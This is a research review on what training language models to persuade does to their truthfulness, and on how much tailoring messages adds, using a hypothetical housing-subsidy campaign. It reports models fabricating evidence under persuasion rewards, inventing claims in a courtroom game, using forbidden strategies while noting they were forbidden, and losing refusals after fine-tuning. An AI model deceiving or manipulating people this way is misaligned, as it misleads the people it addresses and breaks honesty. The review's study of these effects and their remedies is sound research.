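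Earlier models were vulnerable even when they were large and commercial. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an OpenAI product, and Hu and colleagues note that much of the research on emergent misalignment used closed models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The conspiracy experiments included a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards researchers had removed through further training. However, this evidence does not settle whether the strongest models of late 2026 are also vulnerable. Guo and colleagues say it is an open question whether their explanation holds at that scale, or for models whose developers used other methods of safety training.

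Small models are still relevant here because a mediator doesn't need to be large, as the smaller version of Bakker and colleagues' system showed. Someone building a mediator cheaply might well choose an open-weight model like those in these experiments.

### What this implies for a fine-tuned mediator

None of these studies fine-tuned a consensus model, so extending their results to one is an inference. It applies mainly to mediators built from chatbots with safety training, since DeepMind's two systems had little honesty training for fine-tuning to undo.

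Turning a chatbot into a mediator could weaken its refusals before any campaign gets involved. In the closest test, Qi and colleagues trained models in 2024 to summarise conversations. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's hardly changed. Writing group statements is a similar task, so a developer would have to test the particular model rather than assume that harmless training data had left it safe. Refusals and honesty would need separate tests, because a model can lose one and keep the other.

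A campaign that then trained the mediator on its best leaflets might change the model in ways it didn't intend. The model could start taking sides on other questions, which would make it harder to pass off as neutral. It might also become more likely to help with fraud or propaganda.

Losing the model's refusals would matter little to a truthful housing campaign, since current models will generally write its messages anyway. The bigger concern is a model that no longer tells readers when it lacks information. If a reader asked how the subsidy would affect rents in their town and the model had no figures, it might make some up, and a campaign sending thousands of private messages would be unlikely to notice.

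## What training for persuasion does to truthfulness

A campaign that doesn't want its model to lie may still retrain it with a reward for changing people's minds, assuming that accurate arguments work well enough. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the messages are true, and in most experiments that have used such a reward, models became less accurate as they became more persuasive.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

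The best evidence from real people comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The paper reports three experiments involving 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for an assigned position, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation.

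The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In one, called imitation, they fine-tuned a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations as a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

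This is the same kind of reranking a consensus model does, except that the scores predict belief change instead of agreement. Their reward model is the closest published equivalent of the one the housing campaign would need, although it started from a general-purpose model. The Habermas Machine's reward model, which was trained on the rankings of 2,473 people, gives an idea of how much data the campaign might need.

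Reranking made two open-weight Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, more persuasive by an average of 2.32 percentage points, from a baseline of 7.3. It also lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.22 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report in their preprint that the smaller model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A campaign with a modest budget could therefore use a good reward model to make a small model much more persuasive.

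The gain was much smaller for commercial models, at 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suspect that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to select from. The researchers also compared only replies written under the same instructions, so a system that chose among more varied replies might do better.

Imitation, by contrast, made no significant difference to persuasion (+0.26 points) but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. A conversation can succeed because the person was easy to persuade, in which case copying it teaches a model little about persuasion. The gain in accuracy is harder to explain. Some of the examples may have come from stronger models that made fewer mistakes, but the study did not test this.

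Reranking reduces accuracy only slightly. If each conversation contains ten checkable claims, it adds one inaccurate claim every four or five conversations. But this loss came from selection alone, because reranking doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the replies. A campaign could therefore keep a model's honesty training intact and still send less accurate messages by choosing the most persuasive ones.

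### More claims, and more false ones

The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts, or what looked like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Instructing the model to provide information worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

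The same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. It therefore made roughly twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. Perhaps the model first used the facts it could state reliably, then added less reliable claims.

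To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, the researchers combined the most effective model, instructions, training and use of personal data. The combination moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed, it moved opinion by 26.1 points. It made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30.0% of them were inaccurate (the preprint gave 29.7% of 22.1 claims). That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

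Those falsehoods appeared without anyone asking for them, and the two versions of GPT-4o show the same pattern in a company's ordinary training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so they can't say whether one difference caused the other.

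Extra claims explain only a small part of the gain in persuasion from reranking. Reranking added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The rest must have come from other qualities the reward model selected for, such as better wording or more relevant claims.

More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. When the researchers gave open-weight models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But pushing a particular model to persuade harder, through its instructions or by selecting its most persuasive replies, made it less accurate.

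*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the idea that the quantity of claims matters more than their truth. Limiting how much the AI could write cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasiveness fell to human levels. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If people had discounted the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. However, these are correlations across a limited set of conditions, and the two counts probably rise and fall together.

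### Rewarding a model only for the verdict

Reranking can only select from replies that a model already writes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In October 2026, Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to study what a persuader learns when it is rewarded only for the change in its listener's belief.

Each of the 1,221 historical trials in their courtroom game came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrication easier to spot than in an open political debate. The prosecutor, a small open-weight model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, had three turns to convince the juror, a larger model. A neutral juror started out 50% convinced of the defendant's guilt and a stubborn one 10%. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's belief over the three turns, plus a small bonus, r_f, for laying out the answer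 correctly:

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f$$

Nothing in the formula rewards or punishes honesty.

Training against the stubborn juror raised the average change in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% when the model had trained against a neutral juror. A model that learns from sceptics, such as the housing campaign's holdouts, may therefore need closer monitoring than one that learns from an undecided audience.

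One of the trials concerned a man accused of murdering Thomas Millwood in 1804, during a panic about a ghost in Hammersmith. The evidence included five weeks of rumours and a relative's warning to Millwood about his white clothes. The prosecutor model added that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. Nothing in the evidence supported this claim, though it sounds like something a witness might have said.

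The researchers also tested the models in two roles they had not been trained for, an estate agent inviting a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. Both prosecutor models fabricated substantially more in these roles than they had before their courtroom training, and the larger one's count more than doubled. A campaign that trained its model on housing subsidies could find that it had become less reliable on other subjects too.

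#### Whether the model knew

A fabrication can be a lie or a mistake. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was an accurate fact about the case. They asked once outside the game and once during it, while the model was still acting as prosecutor.

The models accepted more fabrications as true when they were playing the prosecutor. They also got worse at recognising fabrications as training went on, even though the newer ones were easier to spot. So some of the false claims were probably mistakes that the models could no longer catch. Relying on a model trained to persuade to check its own work is risky, because the training that increases its false claims also makes it worse at noticing them.

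False claims seemed to help win the game. Wei and colleagues compared the juror's final belief with the prosecutor's strategies in 8,800 games, allowing for differences between cases, models and instructions. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with success. Some legitimate strategies, including logical argument, were also among them. The reward did not favor legitimate strategies over the others, so the model could adopt whichever it learned most easily.

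#### What the remedies achieved and cost

Wei and colleagues listed 11 strategies they considered misaligned. Some, such as misrepresentation and false promises, distort the facts, while others, such as threats and posing as an authority, pressure the listener. The simplest remedy was to describe these strategies to the model and tell it which were acceptable. Another was to train the model first on examples of honest persuasion, but the benefit mostly faded during the reward training that followed. The model sometimes noted in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and used it anyway.

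Charging the model for each forbidden strategy worked better:

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f-\lambda\sum_k x_k$$

Here x_k is 1 if the model used strategy k at any point in the game and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for each strategy used, which the researchers set at 0.3. Ignoring the format bonus, a prosecutor that moves the juror from 10% to 96% with two forbidden strategies scores 0.86 − 0.60 = 0.26, while an honest one that moves the juror only to 50% scores 0.40.

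The table shows how each remedy affected the smaller and larger prosecutors. The first two rows describe the models before reinforcement learning, and the rest after it.

| Remedy | Change in forbidden strategies per game (smaller / larger) | Limits and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidance | −6.2% / −13.8% | Faded during reinforcement learning |
| Guidance and honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1% / −16.4% | Mostly faded |
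| Guidance and the penalty | −56.7% / −55.3% | Persuasion rose by only 27.3% / 26.0% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty | −72.1% / −60.5% | Persuasion rose by only 31.0% / 48.5% |
| Training to detect fabrications | Almost none, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning | Detection became nearly perfect |

Without the penalty, persuasion had risen by about 75% for the smaller model and 130% for the larger one. The starting points differed, so the comparison is rough, but honesty clearly reduced the gains in persuasion in this game. The best combination still left both models more persuasive and better behaved than before. According to Wei and colleagues, their balance of the two was comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, which are far stronger models.

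The penalty mostly reduced pressure on the juror and had less effect on distortion. This may be partly because x_k records only whether a strategy appeared, so the penalty is the same for six fabrications as for one. A model that can't avoid fabricating altogether therefore gets no lower penalty for fabricating less. Penalizing each false claim might work better, but the researchers did not try it.

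The last row of the table is the most surprising. Training made the models almost perfect at recognising fabricated claims, but they still used forbidden strategies about as often as before.

The experiment's main limitation is that the juror was a language model. After training, prosecutors used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which seem better suited to a machine that reports its belief as a number than to a person. The juror model also acted as the auditor that looked for forbidden strategies, so its blind spots could have affected both sides of the comparison. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to people, but their direction is more likely to, because the reward would still not depend on the truth if the juror were human.

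### Training for sales, votes and engagement

A consensus model learns from people's preferences between statements, not from changes in their beliefs. Training on preferences can also make a model less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people said which they preferred, and the model learned from the winning message. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what the audience would say about each message.

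The simulated people were all GPT-4o-mini, given different character descriptions. GPT-4o then looked for harmful content in the trained models' messages, and human raters checked its judgments. The table gives the results of the second version. A 50% win rate against the same model before training means no improvement.

| Task and model | Wins against its earlier self | Messages with false or misleading content |
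|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False or misleading content increased in five of the six cases, despite instructions to the models to stay truthful. The falsehoods were often trivial. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description had not mentioned, and a post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80 when the article reported at least 78. The models also became more populist in the election task, where the description of one candidate changed from "defender of our Constitution" to an opponent of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

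El and Zou's headline figures make the trade-off look worse and more consistent than these results do. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different versions of the training. The 6.3% is also the amount by which the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, so it won 56.3% of comparisons. Because deceptive marketing was rare to begin with, the 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The largest increase, 188.6% for Qwen on social media, is more serious, at about 31 more misleading posts per thousand.

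There were exceptions. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so training on an audience's preferences does not always make a model less truthful. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but barely more popular.

El and Zou checked one result by asking people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result. This suggests that training on a simulated audience can produce text that real people prefer, at least for electronics, but it doesn't show that they preferred it because of the misleading details.

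Consensus models were also fine-tuned on text that people had rated highly. Nobody seems to have measured whether this made the models' statements less accurate, so it would be worth comparing the accuracy of a model's factual claims before and after fine-tuning.

### Training a model to mislead less

The same methods can push in the other direction if honesty is part of the reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, devised a measure that looks at what the listener ends up believing. In their house-viewing task, which Wei and colleagues later borrowed, a seller knows five facts about a house and talks to a buyer who does not. The measure is

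$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

where φ stands for the true facts, b₀ and bₙ are the buyer's beliefs before and after the conversation, and n is the number of messages the seller sent. The double bars mean the total gap between belief and truth, added up over the five facts. If the house has no garage and the buyer goes from thinking a garage 50% likely to 90% likely, the gap grows by 0.4.

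This measure catches deception that a fact-check of each sentence would miss. Suppose a house has no garage, and the seller never mentions one but talks at length about where the buyer's two cars will go. The seller has said nothing false, yet the buyer's belief has moved away from the truth. The measure's correlation with human ratings of deception was 0.79, higher than that of four other measures. One weakness is that it adds the facts together, so a seller can cancel out a lie about the garage by telling the truth about the garden.

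The models misled their listeners even though nobody had instructed them to deceive. The usual training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant did not reliably prevent this. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, that training cut the score for misleading from 0.44 to 0.13 when the model gave nutrition advice, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.49 when the model was selling a house. In the house sale, the raw model may just have been too bad at selling to mislead anyone effectively.

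Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the raw Llama model on the house-viewing task. The table compares some of the results.

| Version of the 8-billion-parameter model | Success at the task | Score for misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Standard assistant, no further training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Method A, rewarded for success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Method A, rewarded for not misleading | 0.39 | 0.28 |
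| Method B, rewarded for not misleading | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The lowest score for misleading, 0.11, is 77.6% below the standard assistant's. Success at the task also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. The training itself, rather than the reward for honesty, may have caused this drop, because Method A lowered success to 0.40 even when the researchers rewarded only success. Imitation halved the score for misleading with almost no loss of success. This fits the political experiments, where imitation made models more accurate and no less persuasive.

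Instructions were much less dependable than training. A 70-billion-parameter Llama instructed to be truthful scored 0.75, the worst result in the comparison. But the listeners in all these tests were language models, and the seller only had to arrange a viewing. A political campaign trying to change a firmly held opinion might have to give up more truthfulness.

### Whether falsehoods help a persuader

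Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether lying makes a model more persuasive by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information when arguing about policy. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use information, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points, but the estimated persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More generally, after they controlled for the total number of claims, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion. They conclude that falsehoods are probably a by-product of persuasive training rather than the cause of its success.

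This seems to conflict with the finding that an accuracy rule cut GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. If lying doesn't help a model persuade people, requiring it to be accurate shouldn't make it less persuasive.

The experiments conflict partly because they changed accuracy by different amounts. The instruction to fabricate changed Llama's accuracy by only 2.5 points, perhaps because the ordinary version already made many mistakes, while the accuracy rule cut GPT-4o's false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%. The published p-value for the fabrication test implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.7 to +0.3 points for the effect on persuasion, so the instruction almost certainly didn't make Llama much more persuasive. But the change in accuracy was too small to show how much a thoroughly dishonest persuader could gain.

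The two-thirds figure also overstates the loss due to honesty, because it includes the conversations in which GPT-4o stopped arguing for its assigned side. In the other conversations, the loss was closer to a third.

The remaining difference may come from the topics. Most policy questions, including housing subsidies, have true and relevant arguments on both sides, so a persuader can fill a conversation without inventing anything. Someone arguing that the moon landing was faked has much less to work with. If so, staying honest makes a persuader much less effective only when its side lacks good true arguments.

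The best support is that the same rule hardly weakened the chatbots arguing against the conspiracy theories. The courtroom game also fits, because its prosecutors had to seek a conviction with a fixed list of evidence, however weak, and penalizing dishonesty made them much less persuasive.

Costello and colleagues counted about 12 checkable claims per conversation under the accuracy rule and between 12 and 13 without it, averaged over chatbots arguing for and against the theories. So the model still had plenty to say under the rule, but it seems to have lacked true statements that made the theories more convincing.

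The success of paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, is harder to reconcile with this. But when GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories with mostly accurate claims, those theories may have had more truth in them, since the level of accuracy was not randomly assigned.

How well a falsehood persuades depends on the audience as well as the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models argued equally well for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own answers, but were less successful in arguing for a falsehood when people were already confident of the truth. The conspiracy experiments recruited people who were unsure, the group with whom a dishonest persuader would expect to do best. So a rule against lying may handicap a persuader more with a poorly informed audience than with one that knows the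 subject.

That study also found that truth gave human persuaders a significant advantage but gave AI models no significant advantage. It suggests that the advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. However, the true claims were always the ones the model would have given if asked neutrally, so the study can't separate the advantage of being right from the advantage of arguing for what the model would have said anyway.

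The explanation is probably right but incomplete. An experiment could test it by having one model argue for policy claims with strong, mixed and weak factual support, and randomly assigning the accuracy rule within each group. If the explanation is right, the rule should reduce persuasion most for the weakly supported claims. The researchers would also need to count the conversations in which the model abandoned its assigned side, so that they did not mistake the effect of those failures for a loss of persuasion caused by accuracy.

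An accuracy rule would weaken some of the housing campaign's messages more than others. It would do little harm to the argument that a subsidy would help some working buyers, but a campaign that depended on promising that the subsidy could never push up prices would lose more, because that promise would be harder to defend honestly.

If the campaign trained its model only on changes in opinion, the model would probably make more false claims in both kinds of message. In the first kind, those claims would bring the campaign little or no benefit, so it could discard replies with unsupported claims before choosing the most persuasive one and lose few supporters. But the persuasion scores would give it no reason to do so, because a reply that wins someone over with a made-up figure scores as well as one that uses a real figure.

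## How much tailoring a message to its audience adds

An ordinary chatbot can already write a good argument for housing subsidies. A converted consensus model would add information about the audience, because it would have a paragraph from each of the two holdouts and a component that uses such paragraphs to predict reactions. In most experiments that measured changes in opinion, giving a language model information about its reader made it only slightly more persuasive or no more persuasive. In the largest experiment, the estimated average gain was less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

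### When tailoring can help

Microtargeting works only if different messages are best for different people and the sender can predict which message suits whom. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes a body of research suggesting that such differences are rare in politics, and that persuasive messages move most people in broadly similar ways, whatever their demographic group.

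Suppose the housing campaign has two messages for 100 opponents of subsidies. One promises a firm limit on the cost, and the other presents the subsidy as a reward for saving. Sixty opponents worry mainly about cost and forty about saving. The invented numbers below show how far each message would move their support on a 100-point scale.

| Situation | Message | Effect on the 60 | Effect on the 40 | Average |
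|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message is best for everyone | Cost limit | +8 | +6 | 7.2 |
| | Reward for saving | +5 | +3 | 4.2 |
| Each group has its own best message | Cost limit | +8 | +2 | 5.6 |
| | Reward for saving | +3 | +7 | 4.6 |

In the first situation, the campaign should send everyone the message about cost. Tailoring gains nothing, even though the 60 are easier to move. In the second situation, sending each group its own best message moves opinion by 7.6 points on average, 2.0 points more than the best single message.

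That gain depends on accurate predictions. If the campaign puts only 80% of each group in the right category, the average falls to 6.6 and half the gain disappears. At 60% the whole gain disappears, and below that the campaign would do better to send everyone the message about cost.

In general, the most that tailoring can add is

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_m \tau_i(m)-\max_m\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i(m)$$

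where τᵢ(m) is how far message m would move person i, and n is the number of people. The first term is the average shift if everyone gets their own best message, and the second is the average shift if everyone gets the best single message. A better reward model brings a campaign closer to G but can't increase it. A language model might increase it by writing new messages for particular readers, though it might also replace the strongest general argument with a weaker personal one.

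### Why the early studies disagreed

In 2022, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested targeting with a fixed set of video adverts about two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first measured how well each advert worked on more than 23,000 Americans. They trained a model on the results and used it to choose adverts for some of the 5,000 people in a second phase. Choosing by one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advert. Using more attributes added nothing, and the benefit varied a lot between the two policies.

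This is encouraging for a campaign that can afford to test adverts on thousands of people. But such a campaign could also find its best advert and show it to everyone. American campaigns already run such tests. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 of them from 2018 and 2020, in which 51 campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. Improving a general message this way makes it harder for a tailored one to beat.

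Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write the messages instead of choosing from a fixed set. Participants supplied facts about themselves, such as their age and party, and GPT-4 used between one and nine of them to write a 200-word argument on one of four issues. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points on average, compared with 6.20 for messages written without personal information and 3.12 for messages tailored to the wrong attributes. The gap between the tailored and untailored messages could easily be chance. But on sanctions against China, tailoring clearly made the messages less persuasive (7.29 points, compared with 11.94 without tailoring). Using nine attributes worked no better than using one.

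They suggest that the best case for a policy may depend on its merits and very little on who is reading. GPT-4 may also have predicted each group's beliefs poorly, or treated everyone in a group as if they held its most common opinion. A message written for a stereotypical older Democrat could put off older Democrats who don't fit the stereotype.

Two other studies reached more favourable conclusions about tailoring. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had ChatGPT rewrite political adverts for people who were either high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. About 800 people in Britain rated adverts that matched their personality as slightly more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) first asked people to compare pairs of iPhone adverts,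 such as one written for extraverts and one for introverts. People tended to prefer the advert that suited their personality, except when the adverts were tailored to agreeableness.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions, whereas Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found the adverts. Simchon and colleagues defend using these ratings by citing their correlation of 0.41 with attitudes, but that is too weak to show that a small rise in ratings means a change of mind. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), which did measure attitudes, supports this explanation. It found that AI messages moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that microtargeted messages worked better than a single generic one.

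The iPhone comparisons also used a different baseline, an advert tailored to the wrong personality. If an extravert prefers an advert written for extraverts to one written for introverts, that shows only that good tailoring beats bad tailoring. The comparisons did not test whether good tailoring beats a strong message written for everyone, which a campaign needs to know.

Researchers have disagreed about which personal information matters. Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts where richer psychological ones would have worked. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) pointed out that campaigns can get demographic facts and routinely use them, but accepted that GPT-4 might not have tailored its messages enough. A consensus model's data differs from both kinds because it contains people's own explanations of their opinions,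 which are more specific to the issue than their age or personality.

### Debates and donation appeals

The most striking result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated online for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another participant. In some debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated another person.

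That figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a human opponent with GPT-4. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% more than a human did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dividing one result by the other (1.812 by 1.219) suggests that tailoring raised the odds by about 49%. This is still a large effect, but the evidence for it is thin. The comparison is between two sets of 150 debates, and its p-value was 0.04, just below the usual threshold.

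The format may also have favoured tailoring. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Choosing an argument that suits the reader may matter more there than in a long conversation, where a model can try many. They found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's tailored and untailored arguments, and suspect that tailoring changed which issues it raised. Human opponents who received the same facts did not become more persuasive, though they had little time to use them.

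Combining studies doesn't yet settle how much tailoring adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (a standardised difference of 0.02). But only one of the seven, the GPT-4 debate experiment, had tailored its messages.

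*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,300 Americans each read six short social media posts for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People wrote some of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest. Each post was written for no one in particular, for someone of the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or for someone with the opposite profile.

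In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first, so better writing by GPT-4.5 can't explain the gain. The human writers were different, though. People trained in behavioural science, writing for profiles the researchers gave them, were replaced by members of the public writing for people like themselves, with a prize for the posts that raised the most. The new writers' posts may have contributed more to the gain than GPT-4.5's did, although the statistical test showed no clear difference between the two.

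In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts about as persuasive as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but found its wrongly tailored posts less persuasive (4.55). The housing campaign is less likely to tailor a message wrongly, because it knows what each holdout objected to and doesn't have to guess from their age or politics.

### When the model has read what people wrote

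The political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the closest test of a consensus model's advantage. Before talking with the AI, participants rated their agreement with a political statement and explained their opinion in their own words. The personalised versions of the AI received both the rating and the explanation.

The researchers tried three ways of using this information. In the first experiment, they added it to the prompt. In the second, they also fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with the person's explanation and further facts such as age, party and trust in AI. In the second and third experiments, they gave the same information to the reward model that picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies. Of the three methods, this one is closest to a consensus model's personalised reward model.

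Together, the three methods added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). None of them added more than 1 point in any experiment. The table compares this gain with other changes the same researchers tested.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
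| Choosing the most persuasive reply, with Llama models | 2.32 points |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message, with GPT-4o | 2.94 points |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message, with GPT-4.5 | 3.60 points |

The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personal information made the AI about 5% more persuasive. A campaign could get the same total effect from an untailored chatbot by talking to about 5% more people. As Simchon and colleagues argue, even small effects matter when a message reaches a very large audience, since elections can be close. But a larger audience increases the effect of the generic message in the same proportion, so tailoring still adds only about 5%.

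These results may underestimate how much tailoring adds in some settings. The estimate of 0.43 covers only conversations, where even an untailored model can learn what someone thinks from their replies. A campaign that sends a single message can't do this, so it might gain more from knowing the reader's objection beforehand. The reward model also had only fairly similar replies to choose from, so it may rarely have found one that suited a particular reader much better.

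Lack of data is a less convincing explanation, since the reward model was trained on more than 56,000 conversations. It seems more likely that a person's written opinion helps more in predicting what they will endorse than in changing their mind. Bakker and colleagues' consensus model won less agreement from people whose paragraphs it had not seen. Whether a participant accepts a statement about housing depends largely on what they already believe. Changing that belief may take a fact they have never considered, and the same fact may persuade many other people.

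*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a later experiment with newer models, offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In its analysis of the strategies models used in conversations, tailored messages were associated with a slightly larger change in opinion (0.08 on the study's scale), and calls to action with a much larger one (0.38). The experiment did not assign these strategies at random, so a model may have called for action mainly when the person already seemed convinced.

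Researchers have not agreed on how much tailoring helps. The literature review in *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) cites studies in which messages tailored to personality or values did better than generic ones, but also large studies that found little benefit over a strong generic prompt. It also describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave to charity.

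### Choosing whom to contact

Personal information can also help a campaign decide whom to contact, which may help more than rewording the message. In the preprint of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the average effect was 9.4 points among all participants but 15.2 among those who had initially disagreed. Knowing which side people are on could therefore add nearly 6 points per conversation, over ten times the gain from tailoring. A consensus model has this information, but a campaign can also get it by asking a single survey question.

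A more ambitious campaign would look for the opponents who are most open to persuasion. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, most of the change came from about half the participants, so a campaign that could identify such people beforehand would nearly double its average effect. What opponents write about the issue might help, because some may sound certain and others torn. But identifying persuadable people could be as hard as predicting which message will persuade them.

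Whom a campaign should contact also depends on what it wants them to do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI conversations raised the proportion who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Signing required a name and an email address. In an exploratory analysis, the conversations affected attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and behaviour mainly among those who did. If the housing campaign wanted signatures, it should probably start with its three supporters, even though their beliefs would barely change.

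Field experiments give some reason to think that choosing whom to contact matters in real elections. Campaign contact has had an average effect of about zero on voters' choices. In one of the rare exceptions, campaigns had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters and faced a candidate with unusually unpopular positions. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) warns that averages can hide effects on particular groups, citing a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect but affected groups differently.

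Choosing the right audience looks more promising than tailoring the words, but it may not have a large effect either. Aggarwal (2023) concludes that even big digital advertising campaigns in presidential elections probably have effects on turnout that differ only modestly between groups of voters.

### Longer relationships and hidden aims

Most of these experiments gave the AI one message or one short conversation, so the small gains they found from tailoring don't rule out larger ones over months. An assistant that people use every day could learn far more about them than a paragraph reveals, return to a subject after seeing which arguments had failed, and perhaps gain their trust. Research on longer relationships has started, but it often focuses on other questions. For example, one long-running trial described in *Tailored to you* (2026) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship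 with its users, and measured their wellbeing and how much they liked the chatbot.

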